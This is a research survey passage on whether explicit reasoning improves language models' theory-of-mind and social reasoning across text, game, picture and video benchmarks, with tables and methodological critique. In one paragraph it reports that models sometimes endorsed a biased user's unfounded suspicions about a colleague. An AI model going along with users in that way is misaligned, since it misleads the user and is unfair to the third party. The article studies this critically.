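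All these scores are harder to interpret because the main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right judgement is always that the action was reasonable. A model that always said "no" would score 100% on mental states. A tendency to say "no" may be why Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on those questions while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. Part of the improvement on SimpleToM that Wu and colleagues got from training could also come from their models becoming more likely to assume that a character is unaware. Adding stories in which Mary does notice the mould would help distinguish understanding from a habit of giving one answer.

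### Reminders worked better than reasoning

Gu and colleagues also gave three ordinary models different kinds of help with the behaviour and judgement questions: a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, a chain-of-thought prompt, and a reminder. The reminder put the mental-state question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt.

| Model and question | No help | General instruction | Chain-of-thought | Reminder |
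|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 47.3% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 14.9% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0% | 9.9% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

Each comparison tests the same model with and without chain-of-thought prompting. It raised five of the six scores by 10 to 25 points, but all three judgement scores stayed below 40%. Moving from 15% to 39% does not require much understanding, because a model that switched to guessing at random would score 50%.

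Chain-of-thought reasoning can fail by leaving out a step. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards a community garden. The task is to predict whether the neighbour will offer to help or will keep away and call animal control. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o listed the facts correctly, then considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away. Its reasoning left out whether the neighbour could know about the snake, and every later step followed from that omission.

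The reminder contained only the models' own earlier answer, so it added no information about the story, but it indicated which fact mattered. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted behaviour almost as accurately as it identified mental states, so its main difficulty had been failing to take the character's knowledge into account unprompted. GPT-4o and Llama had a further problem with judgements, because even with the reminder they still usually labelled an innocent action unreasonable.

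Raising o1's reasoning effort from the default to high made no clear difference. Its behaviour score rose from 58.8% to 60.2% and its judgement score from 32.5% to 33.3%, but both increases were within sampling error.

### A game of hints

SimpleToM's characters never respond to the model. In a game, a player has to act on a guess about what the other players know, and those players' next moves show whether the guess was right. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025; published at ICML 2026) adapts a board game to test models in this way.

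Alice and Bob play against Eve. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve cannot see, such as 1 *star*, 2 *jazz*, 3 *thunder* and 4 *plane*. Each turn goes as follows:

1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives one public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob and Eve separately guess the code.
4. All three players see the guesses and the correct code.

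Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns, and lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. Eve learns from each turn. After this one, she knows that "Zeus" belongs to keyword 3, so if Alice later uses "lightning" for the same keyword, Eve can connect the two. Alice needs hints that Bob can decode because he has the keywords, but that Eve can't decode without them.

Bob benefits from thinking about Eve too. Suppose Alice's hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" could refer to the star, which runs on nuclear fusion, or to jazz fusion, so both 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 fit. In Lupu and colleagues' mathematical model of the game, Bob should give a code *m* a probability proportional to *L*(*m*)^*a* × (1 − *E*(*m*))^*b*. *L* measures how well the code fits the literal hints, and *E* is the probability that Eve would guess it. *a* reflects how much Alice cares about being understood,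 and *b* how much she cares about avoiding Eve. If the two codes fit equally well, *a* and *b* are both 1, and Eve would guess 1-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 2-3-4 with probability 0.2, the weights are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.8, so Bob should favour 2-3-4 by two to one. This is second-order reasoning, because Bob considers that Alice would probably have avoided hints that gave 1-3-4 away to Eve.

### Two experiments borrowed from child psychology

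Lupu and colleagues used the game to test three abilities. Two of them come from the Smarties task, in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and has to say what they first thought was inside, or what another child would think. In the game version, Eve first guesses the keywords. In separate prompts, the experimenters then reveal the real keywords and ask one of two questions:

- What did Eve think the keywords were before she saw them? This tests representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own belief has changed.
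- What would a second interceptor think they were? This tests false belief.

The experiment counts only turns on which Eve's first guess was wrong. An answer passes the weak version if it differs from the real keywords, and the strong version if it matches Eve's original guess. Most models did well on the weak version, with Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and o1 at high effort. No model scored above 10% on the strong version, which is very demanding because the model has to produce the same words again without seeing its original guess. A second interceptor might also reasonably guess different words, so failing the strong version is weak evidence about a model's theory of mind.

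The third ability is perspective taking, tested with an experiment based on Piaget's three-mountains task, in which children describe a model landscape as someone on the other side would see it. After Alice gives her hints, she has to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn, even the first, when she has no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance. Stressing in the prompt that Eve does not know the keywords made no difference. Lupu and colleagues describe the error as answering from privileged information, the same mistake GPT-4o made about the snake. They also point out that if Alice expects Eve to find the code, she should have chosen other hints.

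Lupu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are significantly worse at these tasks than older models. The conference summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' difficulties to those of children under five. Both claims need qualification. Most models passed the weak false-belief version, which is the closest to what young children fail, and Llama predicted Eve's actual guess less accurately than the other models did. A model that always predicted Eve would guess the true code would be right about 52% of the time, and this may be the best single prediction if her wrong guesses are spread over many codes. How often a model predicts interception is therefore a poor measure of whether it understands Eve's position. The models' explanations on the first turn are better evidence, since only Llama's included the point that Eve could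 do no better than guess at random.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. Privileged information describes the mistake but does not explain why reasoning models would make it more often. The comparison is between different models, not the same model with thinking on and off. Unfinished answers may have caused the losses from long reasoning that Gong and colleagues found, but they are an unlikely explanation here because models rarely came near the generous token limits.

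In the game itself, reasoning models often did better. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob, then replayed them with models in place of Bob or Eve.

| Player | Wrong guesses as Bob | Codes found as Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 12.7 | 14.0 |

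Twenty wrong guesses as Bob would mean losing all ten games that way. Claude came close to the human players, and both reasoning models were better than Llama at finding codes as Eve. Ten games are too few for precise comparisons, but the results do not suggest that reasoning made models play worse. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on ExploreToM's belief stories did no better than the original in either role, so the training did not carry over to the game.

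Playing a game well does not prove that a model reasoned about the other players. In *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, models persuaded people more successfully than human persuaders did, and the paper suggests that rhetorical strategies can achieve this without explicit reasoning about what the listener knows or wants. Decrypto is harder to win through rhetoric alone, but skill at word association helps in every role.

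### Hearing only one side

A chatbot asked about a quarrel at work gets less information than SimpleToM provides. It did not see what happened, and the person describing the quarrel may be wrong about the other side's intentions. In November 2026, Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* introduced a way to test assistants in this situation using simulated people, each played by a language model. One of them, the target, has a hidden motive and interacts with several others, including one who represents the user. The simulated user then describes the events to an AI assistant, which has to infer the target's motive.

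In the simulation, the researchers assigned the motive before the dialogue began, so answers about it can be checked. When a real colleague rewrites someone's slides the night before a meeting, nobody else can be certain whether the aim was to help or to take over, and annotators can only agree on a likely interpretation. ToMATO similarly uses its characters' hidden thoughts as an answer key, but collects them during the conversation.

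An assistant may not be able to infer the answer even when that answer can be checked. The target may act in a way that fits several motives, or the user may leave out the detail that would settle the matter. The framework partly addresses this by also testing assistants that observe the whole interaction. Comparing the two conditions shows how much worse an assistant does when it hears only the user's account.

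凤凰网's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes tests of 12 models and a dataset of more than 20,000 samples. The models were markedly less accurate when they relied on the user's account, and worse still when the user was biased. They sometimes endorsed unfounded suspicions, and they often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer. Longer conversations did not reliably help, even though the models could ask questions, because they tended to stick to what they had already said. The report gives no accuracy figures and does not compare models with and without reasoning.

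An assistant in this position has to consider the user's mind as well as the target's. Suppose a colleague is equally likely to be hostile or helpful. A fair-minded user would describe the colleague's behaviour as an attack 80% of the time if the colleague was hostile and 20% of the time if she was helpful. If this user says "she attacked me", the probability of hostility should rise from 50% to 80%. An insecure user might say the same thing 90% of the time about a hostile colleague and 70% of the time about a helpful one, so the complaint should raise the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. An assistant that recognises the user's insecurity but still treats the account as neutral has the gap that SimpleToM measures between inferring a mental state and using it.

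### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Written reasoning steps can plausibly help in SimpleToM and Decrypto, where the model has more information than the character and needs to separate it from what the character knows. They are less likely to be enough in Google's test, where the model has less information than the people involved. Reasoning cannot recover a detail the user never mentioned, though it might prompt a useful question.

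SimpleToM's results are the only ones above that isolate the effect of explicit reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap in most cases but did not close it, and extra reasoning effort had no measurable effect on o1. Those models date from 2024. GPT-5's scores show that the gap persists in a newer model, but not whether GPT-5 would have done worse without reasoning. A direct test would run a recent model with thinking on and off, on stories where the character is sometimes aware of the problem and sometimes not.

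Training a model to connect users' beliefs to tasks may help more than asking it to reason step by step. *Beyond Words* (2026) used reinforcement learning on examples that link what a user believes to the actual state of a task. The trained model reasoned better about users' mental states and performed better on the tasks that depended on them.

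## What reasoning adds when the evidence is visual

All the reasoning experiments described so far used text. Several studies have tested whether writing out reasoning steps helps models answer questions about pictures and video of people, and most found small or inconsistent effects.

### One question, with and without steps

Kong, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *SIV-Bench*, ask about a clip in which an adult finds a child hiding under a table. Why does he bend down slowly? The five options include calming the child, playing a game and physical discomfort. A multimodal model typically gets from the clip to an answer like this:

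1. Software takes still frames from the clip, often at equal intervals.
2. An encoder converts each frame into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. If the model accepts sound, another encoder does the same for the audio.
3. The software adds the question and the options as text.
4. The model writes its answer.

Explicit reasoning adds text between the third and fourth steps. The model might write that the man lowers himself to the child's height, that adults do this to seem less threatening, and that he therefore wants to calm the child. The frames and their encoding stay the same, so this text cannot recover anything the sampling missed, but it can bring in details from the frames that a direct answer would have left out.

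As in text, later reasoning steps build on earlier mistakes, such as a claim that a man moves slowly because his back hurts. A text test would usually include a sentence describing how and where he bent down, which the model could copy.

### Questions and scores in SIV-Bench

SIV-Bench has 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, with an average length of 32 seconds. They show 14 kinds of relationship, such as parent and child or coach and player. The 5,455 questions fall into three groups:

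| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social scene understanding | Visible actions, expressions, clothing and surroundings | What is the man at the desk wearing? |
| Social state reasoning | Emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships | Why does the adult bend down slowly? |
| Social dynamics prediction | What happens next, or what would happen if something were different | Where will the player go after being escorted off the field? |

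Gemini 2.0 Flash generated about ten questions from each clip, and GPT-4o mini added four wrong options to each question. Kong and colleagues then had three models answer the questions and discarded any that all three got right. Human annotators checked the rest, kept the 3,096 on which they agreed, and wrote 2,359 new ones. Discarding the questions that all three models got right makes the test harder than an ordinary sample of questions about people. It should also leave more room for reasoning to help, because it removes many questions that models can answer immediately.

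| Model | Scene | State | Prediction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.07% | 54.30% | 60.45% | 61.65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.73% | 52.25% | 59.02% | 58.80% |
| GPT-4o | 79.10% | 52.73% | 59.02% | 58.02% |
| o4-mini | 78.83% | 50.47% | 56.89% | 55.68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.22% | 40.24% | 42.69% | 44.02% |
| LLaVA-Video | 50.22% | 39.33% | 41.60% | 41.09% |

The larger models describe what is visible fairly well but do much worse at identifying people's feelings, intentions and relationships. Without the video, the five models that Kong and colleagues tested scored only 21% to 25%, so the questions and answer options alone provide little help in finding the correct answers.

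Models struggle most with identifying relationships. They often mistake a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates. In one case, they labelled two friends in different teams' uniforms as teammates. Reasoning could plausibly correct that mistake, since different uniforms suggest opposing teams. It is less likely to help when a model has missed a visible sign of someone's age or role. Relationship questions also have 14 options instead of five, so the low scores are partly due to a lower chance of guessing correctly.

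### A step-by-step prompt on SIV-Bench

Kong and colleagues asked all 12 models to write out their reasoning before answering. They report the results in an appendix and call the experiment preliminary.

| Model | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 42.06% | 41.79% | −0.27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 41.97% | 41.22% | −0.75 |
| LLaVA-Video | 41.09% | 40.13% | −0.96 |
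| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.02% | 44.76% | +0.74 |
| InternVL3-8B | 45.82% | 44.99% | −0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.80% | 59.13% | +0.33 |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.46% | 55.25% | −0.21 |
| o4-mini | 55.68% | 55.79% | +0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 58.02% | 57.91% | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.40% | 56.53% | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.87% | 57.71% | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.65% | 61.77% | +0.12 |

Five models improved and seven got worse, but no score changed by a full point. LLaVA-Video fell the most, with about 52 fewer correct answers. A drop of this size could be due to chance if more than about 13% of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kong and colleagues do not report how many did.

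The main scores contain an inconsistency of similar size. GPT-4o equals or beats Qwen2.5-VL-72B in all three task groups but has a lower overall score, which is impossible if both models were scored the same way on the same questions. Differences of less than a point therefore carry little information.

The near-zero average is more informative, because a large benefit should have shown up across 5,455 questions, but the set-up may have hidden a smaller one. Kong and colleagues found that several small models broke the required format when they wrote out their reasoning, so the scoring program could not find their answers. They also added the instruction to reason to the front of their standard prompt, which includes a line against giving explanations. If that line stayed in, the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and some models may not have written any reasoning.

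o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer even with the standard prompt, so that prompt did not test them without reasoning. The appendix gives only overall accuracy, so step-by-step reasoning could have helped on questions about intentions and hurt on questions about clothing without changing the total.

*Social Genome* (2025), a benchmark of video clips with human-written reasoning, also tests chain-of-thought prompting, which did not substantially improve most models' answers. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored 6% to 8% higher with chain-of-thought once the prompt contained about four worked examples. The paper suggests that people often don't make social inferences in a chain of steps, and that models may have learned less useful patterns for social reasoning than for mathematics, but it tests neither explanation. GPT-4o's gain suggests that a model may need examples of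 good social reasoning before chain-of-thought prompting helps.

### Telling the model to think about minds

*R3-VQA* (2025) tested a prompt that encourages models to analyse the characters' mental states and the surrounding events, and to link them into a causal chain.

Experts annotated each of the benchmark's 316 videos with such chains. In one video, a man holds out his hand, but the person in front of him doesn't notice. The man feels embarrassed and wants to hide what he was doing, so he puts the hand on his head as if he had meant to all along. GPT-4o turned the chains into 4,840 questions about single events, mental states and causes. People wrote another 316 questions, which the researchers kept only if Gemini 1.5 Pro got them wrong.

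This table gives accuracy on the 4,840 generated questions for eight of the 17 model set-ups.

| Model | Video only | With subtitles | With subtitles and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.23% | 82.64% | 83.08% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.59% | 64.63% | 74.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video input | 77.39% | 77.31% | 78.04% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, frame input | 67.31% | 73.22% | 67.95% |
| InternVL2-76B | 61.43% | 75.19% | 74.86% |
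| PLLaVA-34B | 62.52% | 74.28% | 74.90% |
| PLLaVA-7B | 30.25% | 29.28% | 24.67% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 58.95% | 69.21% | 36.76% |

In the paper's results, the prompt improved performance in seven of the 17 set-ups and reduced it in ten, although the paper states that it improved performance for every model except mPLUG-Owl3.

The largest gain, almost ten points for GPT-4o mini, probably has another cause. Subtitles alone raised most capable models' scores by several points, but GPT-4o mini's results with subtitles are identical to its video-only results in six of the seven question categories, so the model may not have received the subtitles in that condition. When the researchers added the prompt, its accuracy on factual questions about events jumped from 62% to 82%, as one would expect if the subtitles had been added at the same time. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy instead fell back almost to its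 video-only level with the prompt, as if the subtitles had been left out.

mPLUG-Owl3's score fell by 32 points to far below its video-only score, so missing subtitles cannot explain the drop. Many of its responses may have been in the wrong format, since the scoring program accepted only answers that matched an option exactly.

On the 316 human-written questions, the prompt raised accuracy in four of the eight set-ups with published results and lowered it in the other four. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 48.73% to 53.80%, or 16 more correct answers. GPT-4o also became more consistent on the generated questions, answering every question about a chain correctly for 102 of 347 chains, up from 88. These results suggest a modest benefit for a strong model, although they don't show how much reasoning the model wrote before answering.

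### Training on causal chains

*Read the Room* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the successor to R3-VQA, does not report a test of this prompt. It renames the benchmark R3-Bench and adds a training set of about 41,000 questions on 2,812 film clips. GPT-4o built the causal chains from scripts, dialogue and human descriptions of the clips, then wrote questions about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each question and answer against the video, and only those it judged accurate stayed in the set.

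Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 13,000 of these questions in two ways, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward depended on the answer and the format, as in Lu and colleagues' text experiments.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3-Bench, generated questions | 74.90% | 88.74% | 86.88% |
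| R3-Bench, human-written questions | 31.96% | 42.09% | 39.87% |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | 61.51% | 65.38% | 68.40% |
| IntentQA | 82.38% | 87.77% | 90.58% |

The gains on the generated questions are the hardest to interpret because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test questions using similar rules, so a model could improve by learning how GPT-4o phrases a correct answer. Accuracy also rose on the other three tests, which have different question writers, so the model learned something more general. On the human-written questions, though, the model was still far below Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.18%) and people (80.06%).

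Supervised fine-tuning worked better on R3-Bench, while reinforcement learning worked better on the two outside tests. In text, training with written reasoning also carried over better to an unfamiliar benchmark. We can't tell whether the same effect occurred here, because Niu and colleagues did not train a comparison model by reinforcement learning without reasoning. Their experiment shows that training on questions about causes helps, but not whether writing out the causes does.

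Niu and colleagues' consistency scores are a reason for caution about correct answers to "why" questions. Strong models often explained correctly why something happened but got a simpler question about the event itself wrong. The researchers attribute this to the models using common sense and eliminating options that did not occur in the video. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model answered every question correctly on 35.73% of chains, up from 12.68%, compared with 60.47% for people.

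### Perception, then situation, then norm

The best evidence that reasoning can help with visual social questions comes from a prompt that fixes the order of the steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, divide the reasoning into three stages:

1. Perception: describe only what is visible, such as actions, postures and objects.
2. Situation: work out what kind of interaction would explain these details.
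3. Norm: use social conventions to decide which answer is most plausible.

In one picture, a person is drinking while someone else tries to talk to them. A speaker asks the drinker whether they are planning to set a record for not speaking, and the model has to work out what the speaker means. In the perception stage, the model records the drink and the attempt at conversation. In the situation stage, it infers that the drinking is interfering with the conversation. In the norm stage, it recognises the remark as a humorous request to say something.

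Park and colleagues tested the method on VAGUE, which pairs each of about 1,700 ambiguous remarks with a picture, and on MoMentS, which uses video frames to ask about beliefs, intentions and emotions. The table gives accuracy with direct answers and how many points each kind of prompt changes it by.

| Model | VAGUE: direct | VAGUE: step by step | VAGUE: CoCoT | MoMentS: direct | MoMentS: step by step | MoMentS: CoCoT |
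|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.60% | −1.60 | +5.83 | 70.68% | −2.56 | +1.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.92% | −3.40 | +4.38 | 63.75% | −2.40 | −0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.25% | +5.07 | +14.37 | 55.00% | −2.00 | +5.00 |
| o1 | 59.82% | +2.75 | +1.77 | 67.60% | −3.41 | +1.55 |
| o3-mini | 38.15% | +2.06 | +5.49 | 56.00% | −3.06 | +2.00 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 59.21% | +0.78 | +2.81 | 62.95% | −0.52 | −0.40 |
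| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 73.05% | −0.78 | +4.35 | 64.80% | +2.00 | +6.51 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.73% | +3.58 | +4.92 | 45.82% | +2.39 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.52% | −0.03 | +5.90 | 49.00% | −11.91 | −7.80 |

On still pictures, CoCoT improved all nine models by an average of 5.5 points. An ordinary step-by-step prompt helped five and hurt four. On video frames, the ordinary prompt lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, while CoCoT raised it for six.

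The gains on video are much less certain than those on pictures. Park and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6 points on MoMentS, but the nine changes in their table average only 0.9 points over direct answers and 3.3 over step-by-step prompting. With 325 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points either way. Of the 18 changes, only Qwen's drop with ordinary step-by-step prompting is clearly too large to attribute to chance.

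The gains on VAGUE are not explained by describing the picture in more detail. Park and colleagues also tried an existing method in which the model first lists the objects in the picture, their attributes and their relationships. This lowered accuracy on VAGUE for all nine models, by 4 to 13 points. Such a list can include who is holding what, but it doesn't explain why a remark about it would be funny.

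On VAGUE, GPT-4o's accuracy rose with each added stage, from 61.6% with a direct answer to 63.5%, 65.5% and 67.4%. On MoMentS, it fell from 70.7% to 68.5% with perception alone and 66.4% with perception and situation, then rose to 72.3% with all three stages. Park and colleagues suggest that the model described video frames less reliably, so the early stages misled it until the last one put the descriptions in context. An object detector did find a smaller share of the things GPT-4o mentioned in the MoMentS frames (72.5%) than in the VAGUE pictures (81.2%). However, only the last stage includes an instruction to compare the answer options, which may be enough to explain the recovery.

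### Predicting who will use a robot's tray

*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) reports preliminary results on a practical task with no list of interpretations to choose from. A robot holds a tray in a public space while its camera records the people nearby. Each clip stops about a second before the moment of interest, and the model has to predict whether a particular person will take something from the tray or put something on it. The person does so in 25 of the 100 clips.

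A model that always answered "No" would be right 75% of the time and useless to the robot. The researchers therefore report F1, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of "Yes" answers that are correct.
- Recall is the share of people who used the tray for whom the model answered "Yes".

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Always answering "No" gives an F1 of 0. Always answering "Yes" gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40, which makes 0.40 a sensible minimum for a useful model.

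With thinking off, the smallest Qwen model (0.8B) almost always answered "No" and found one of the 25 people, so its F1 was close to zero. With thinking on, its F1 was 0.44. The larger Qwen3.5-35B reached 0.42 without thinking, although Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues conclude that thinking is necessary. The counts in this table were calculated from their published scores.

| Model and setting | People found, of 25 | False alarms, of 75 | Accuracy | F1 |
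|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking on | 17 | 35 | 57% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking off | 9 | 9 | 75% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking on | 18 | 33 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 1,024 thinking tokens | 21 | 42 | 54% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 8,192 thinking tokens | 24 | 45 or 46 | 53% or 54% | 0.51 |
| Always "Yes" | 25 | 75 | 25% | 0.40 |
| People, on average | 21 or 22 | about 9 | 87% | 0.77 |

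Thinking made Qwen3.5-35B say "Yes" far more often. It found twice as many of the people who used the tray, but its false alarms rose from 9 to 33 and its accuracy fell by 15 points. Subtracting the share of false alarms from the share of people found can separate better judgement from a greater readiness to say "Yes". This score is zero for any model that guesses or always gives the same answer. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-35B's score only from 0.24 to 0.28, while humans scored about 0.74.

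Raising Qwen3.8-Max's thinking limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased its F1 from 0.48 to 0.51. The model found three more people and raised three or four more false alarms. The lower limit had sometimes interrupted the model's reasoning, so part of this small gain may come from letting it finish.

In their reasoning traces, the models often reduced the task to whether the person was approaching. This may explain why false alarms were so common, since many people who approach a robot walk past it. The human judges could also use the person's gaze, whether their hands were full and whether they were slowing down.

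### How far the contrast with text goes

GPT-4o has been tested on both text and video, which allows a rough comparison. The numbers in the text rows below come from Kim and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues.

| Test | Material | Change with step-by-step prompting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi, false belief | Text | +37.5 |
| ParaphrasedToMi, true belief | Text | −22.5 |
| FANToM, all questions right | Text | +29.6 |
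| SimpleToM, behaviour | Text | +13.3 |
| MMToM-QA | Text | −0.5 |
| VAGUE | Pictures | −1.6 |
| MoMentS | Video frames | −2.6 |
| SIV-Bench | Video | −0.1 |

The large changes in accuracy are all on text tests about who knows what. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference on text questions about goals, which include many in MMToM-QA, or for GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMBench questions about intentions, desires and non-literal remarks. Social video tests mostly ask about emotions, intentions and relationships. MoMentS includes some questions about who knows what, but it also covers intentions, emotions and non-literal remarks. The kind of question could therefore account for much of the difference between text and video.

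Comparing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini gives no sign that reasoning hurts accuracy more on video than on text, although the models differ in other ways too. On the video benchmark SIV-Bench, o4-mini scored 2.3 points lower than GPT-4o. On Gong and colleagues' three text tests, it scored between 6.0 points lower and 0.6 points higher.

No published study appears to have tested the same models, with and without reasoning, on both text theory-of-mind questions and social video. The closest is *Video-MME-v2* (2026), which tests models on general video with and without subtitles. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 3.8 points without subtitles and by 5.8 with them, but lowered KimiVL-16B's by 3.3 points in both conditions. Reasoning can therefore help with video, and subtitles may increase the benefit, but this result may not apply to questions about people.

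General step-by-step prompts have produced large gains on some text tests of belief tracking, but little or no gain on most social video tests of models from 2024 and 2025. More specific prompts have sometimes helped with pictures, and less reliably with video. These results are too mixed to support the broader claim that reasoning helps in text but not in video, and none of the studies shows that the video itself limits the benefit.

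To test whether the form of the evidence affects how much reasoning helps, researchers could give one model the same questions about the same clips, both as video and as full descriptions written by people who watched them. The model would answer each version with thinking on and off. Suppose thinking raised accuracy from 60% to 75% with the descriptions and from 50% to 52% with the video. Neither the model nor the kind of question could explain the 13-point difference in gains.

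## Whether model explanations match human explanations

Step-by-step prompts hardly changed accuracy on most social video tests, but the steps could still be useful if they matched the reasons a person would give. To check this, researchers need people's reasons for the same answers and a way to compare texts that may share few words. *Social Genome* and a hard subset of SIV-Bench provide both, but neither compares one person's explanation with another's.

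### Two explanations for one answer

In the SIV-Bench clip of a child hiding under a table, an adult bends down slowly. Suppose a person and a model both answer that he wants to calm the child, and give these reasons:

| Step | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The child is curled up under the table (visual) | The man bends down slowly (visual) |
| 2 | The man lowers his voice (vocal) | He holds out an open hand (visual) |
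| 3 | People speak softly to someone who is frightened (external knowledge) | The child looks up at him (visual) |
| 4 | | Adults move slowly when a child is scared (external knowledge) |

The person and the model both get full marks on a multiple-choice test, but the person relied partly on sound and the model only on visual evidence. The labels follow *Social Genome*, which separates the words people speak ("verbal") from how they speak them ("vocal"). External knowledge is anything the viewer brings to the clip, such as knowing what a high five means.

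Several measures of agreement use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, the four steps in a model's explanation might have similarities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.65 to their closest human steps.

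| Measure | How it works | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace similarity | Compares one embedding of each complete trace | A single number, at most 1 |
| Matched-step similarity | Finds the closest human step for each model step, then averages | 0.45 |
| Close matches | Counts model steps with a similarity above 0.6 | 1 |
| Order of evidence | Compares the two sequences of labels | 0.57 |
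| Shared types of evidence | Counts steps of each type that both traces contain | 1 visual, 0 vocal, 1 external knowledge |
| Shared emotions | Counts emotion words that both traces contain | 0 |
| Difference in length | Subtracts one number of steps from the other | 1 |

The order score is 1 − *d*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of steps in the two sequences and *d* is the smallest number of label deletions and insertions that turns one sequence into the other. Here, *d* is 3 (two "visual" labels deleted and one "vocal" label inserted), so the score is 1 − 3/7.

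Each measure can mislead. If the model had written only its fourth step, its matched-step similarity would rise to 0.65, even though it would leave out most of the person's evidence. Counting types of evidence ignores content, so a smile and a clenched fist both count as visual. A literal comparison counts "frightened" and "scared" as a mismatch. Embeddings often place "he is angry" close to "he is not angry" because the sentences share a topic.

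Another option is to have a judge model rate how similar the two explanations are. It can treat "frightened" and "scared" as synonyms, but its ratings depend on its instructions and biases.

### Human and model traces in Social Genome

*Social Genome* uses 272 clips of about a minute each and 1,486 questions from the Social-IQ 2.0 test set. For each question, one person wrote a reasoning trace and other people checked it. The traces contain 5,777 steps, an average of 3.9 per trace. About 44% of the steps cite something visible, 27% spoken words and 17% how someone speaks. About half draw on external knowledge.

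The people who wrote the traces could see the correct answer, so the traces are justifications of a known answer and may differ from the reasoning people would use to find it. In a pilot, the researchers compared traces written with and without the answer shown, and found that showing it did not affect the traces' detail, structure or coherence. They do not report whether it affected which evidence people cited.

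The models may also have written their explanations after choosing an answer, since the prompt asks for a letter and then for "the reasoning steps you took to get to this answer". The benchmark's comparison of answers with and without steps is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering, as with the answer-first HiToM prompt.

The researchers also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table shows scores from the *Social Genome* preprint for three models with no examples and with 16.

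| Model and number of examples | Accuracy | Whole-trace similarity | Matched-step similarity | Order of evidence | Difference in steps | Shared external-knowledge steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0 | 74.4% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 5.1 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 16 | 65.3% | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o, 0 | 71.0% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 4.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, 16 | 71.3% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 3.8 | 1.24 |
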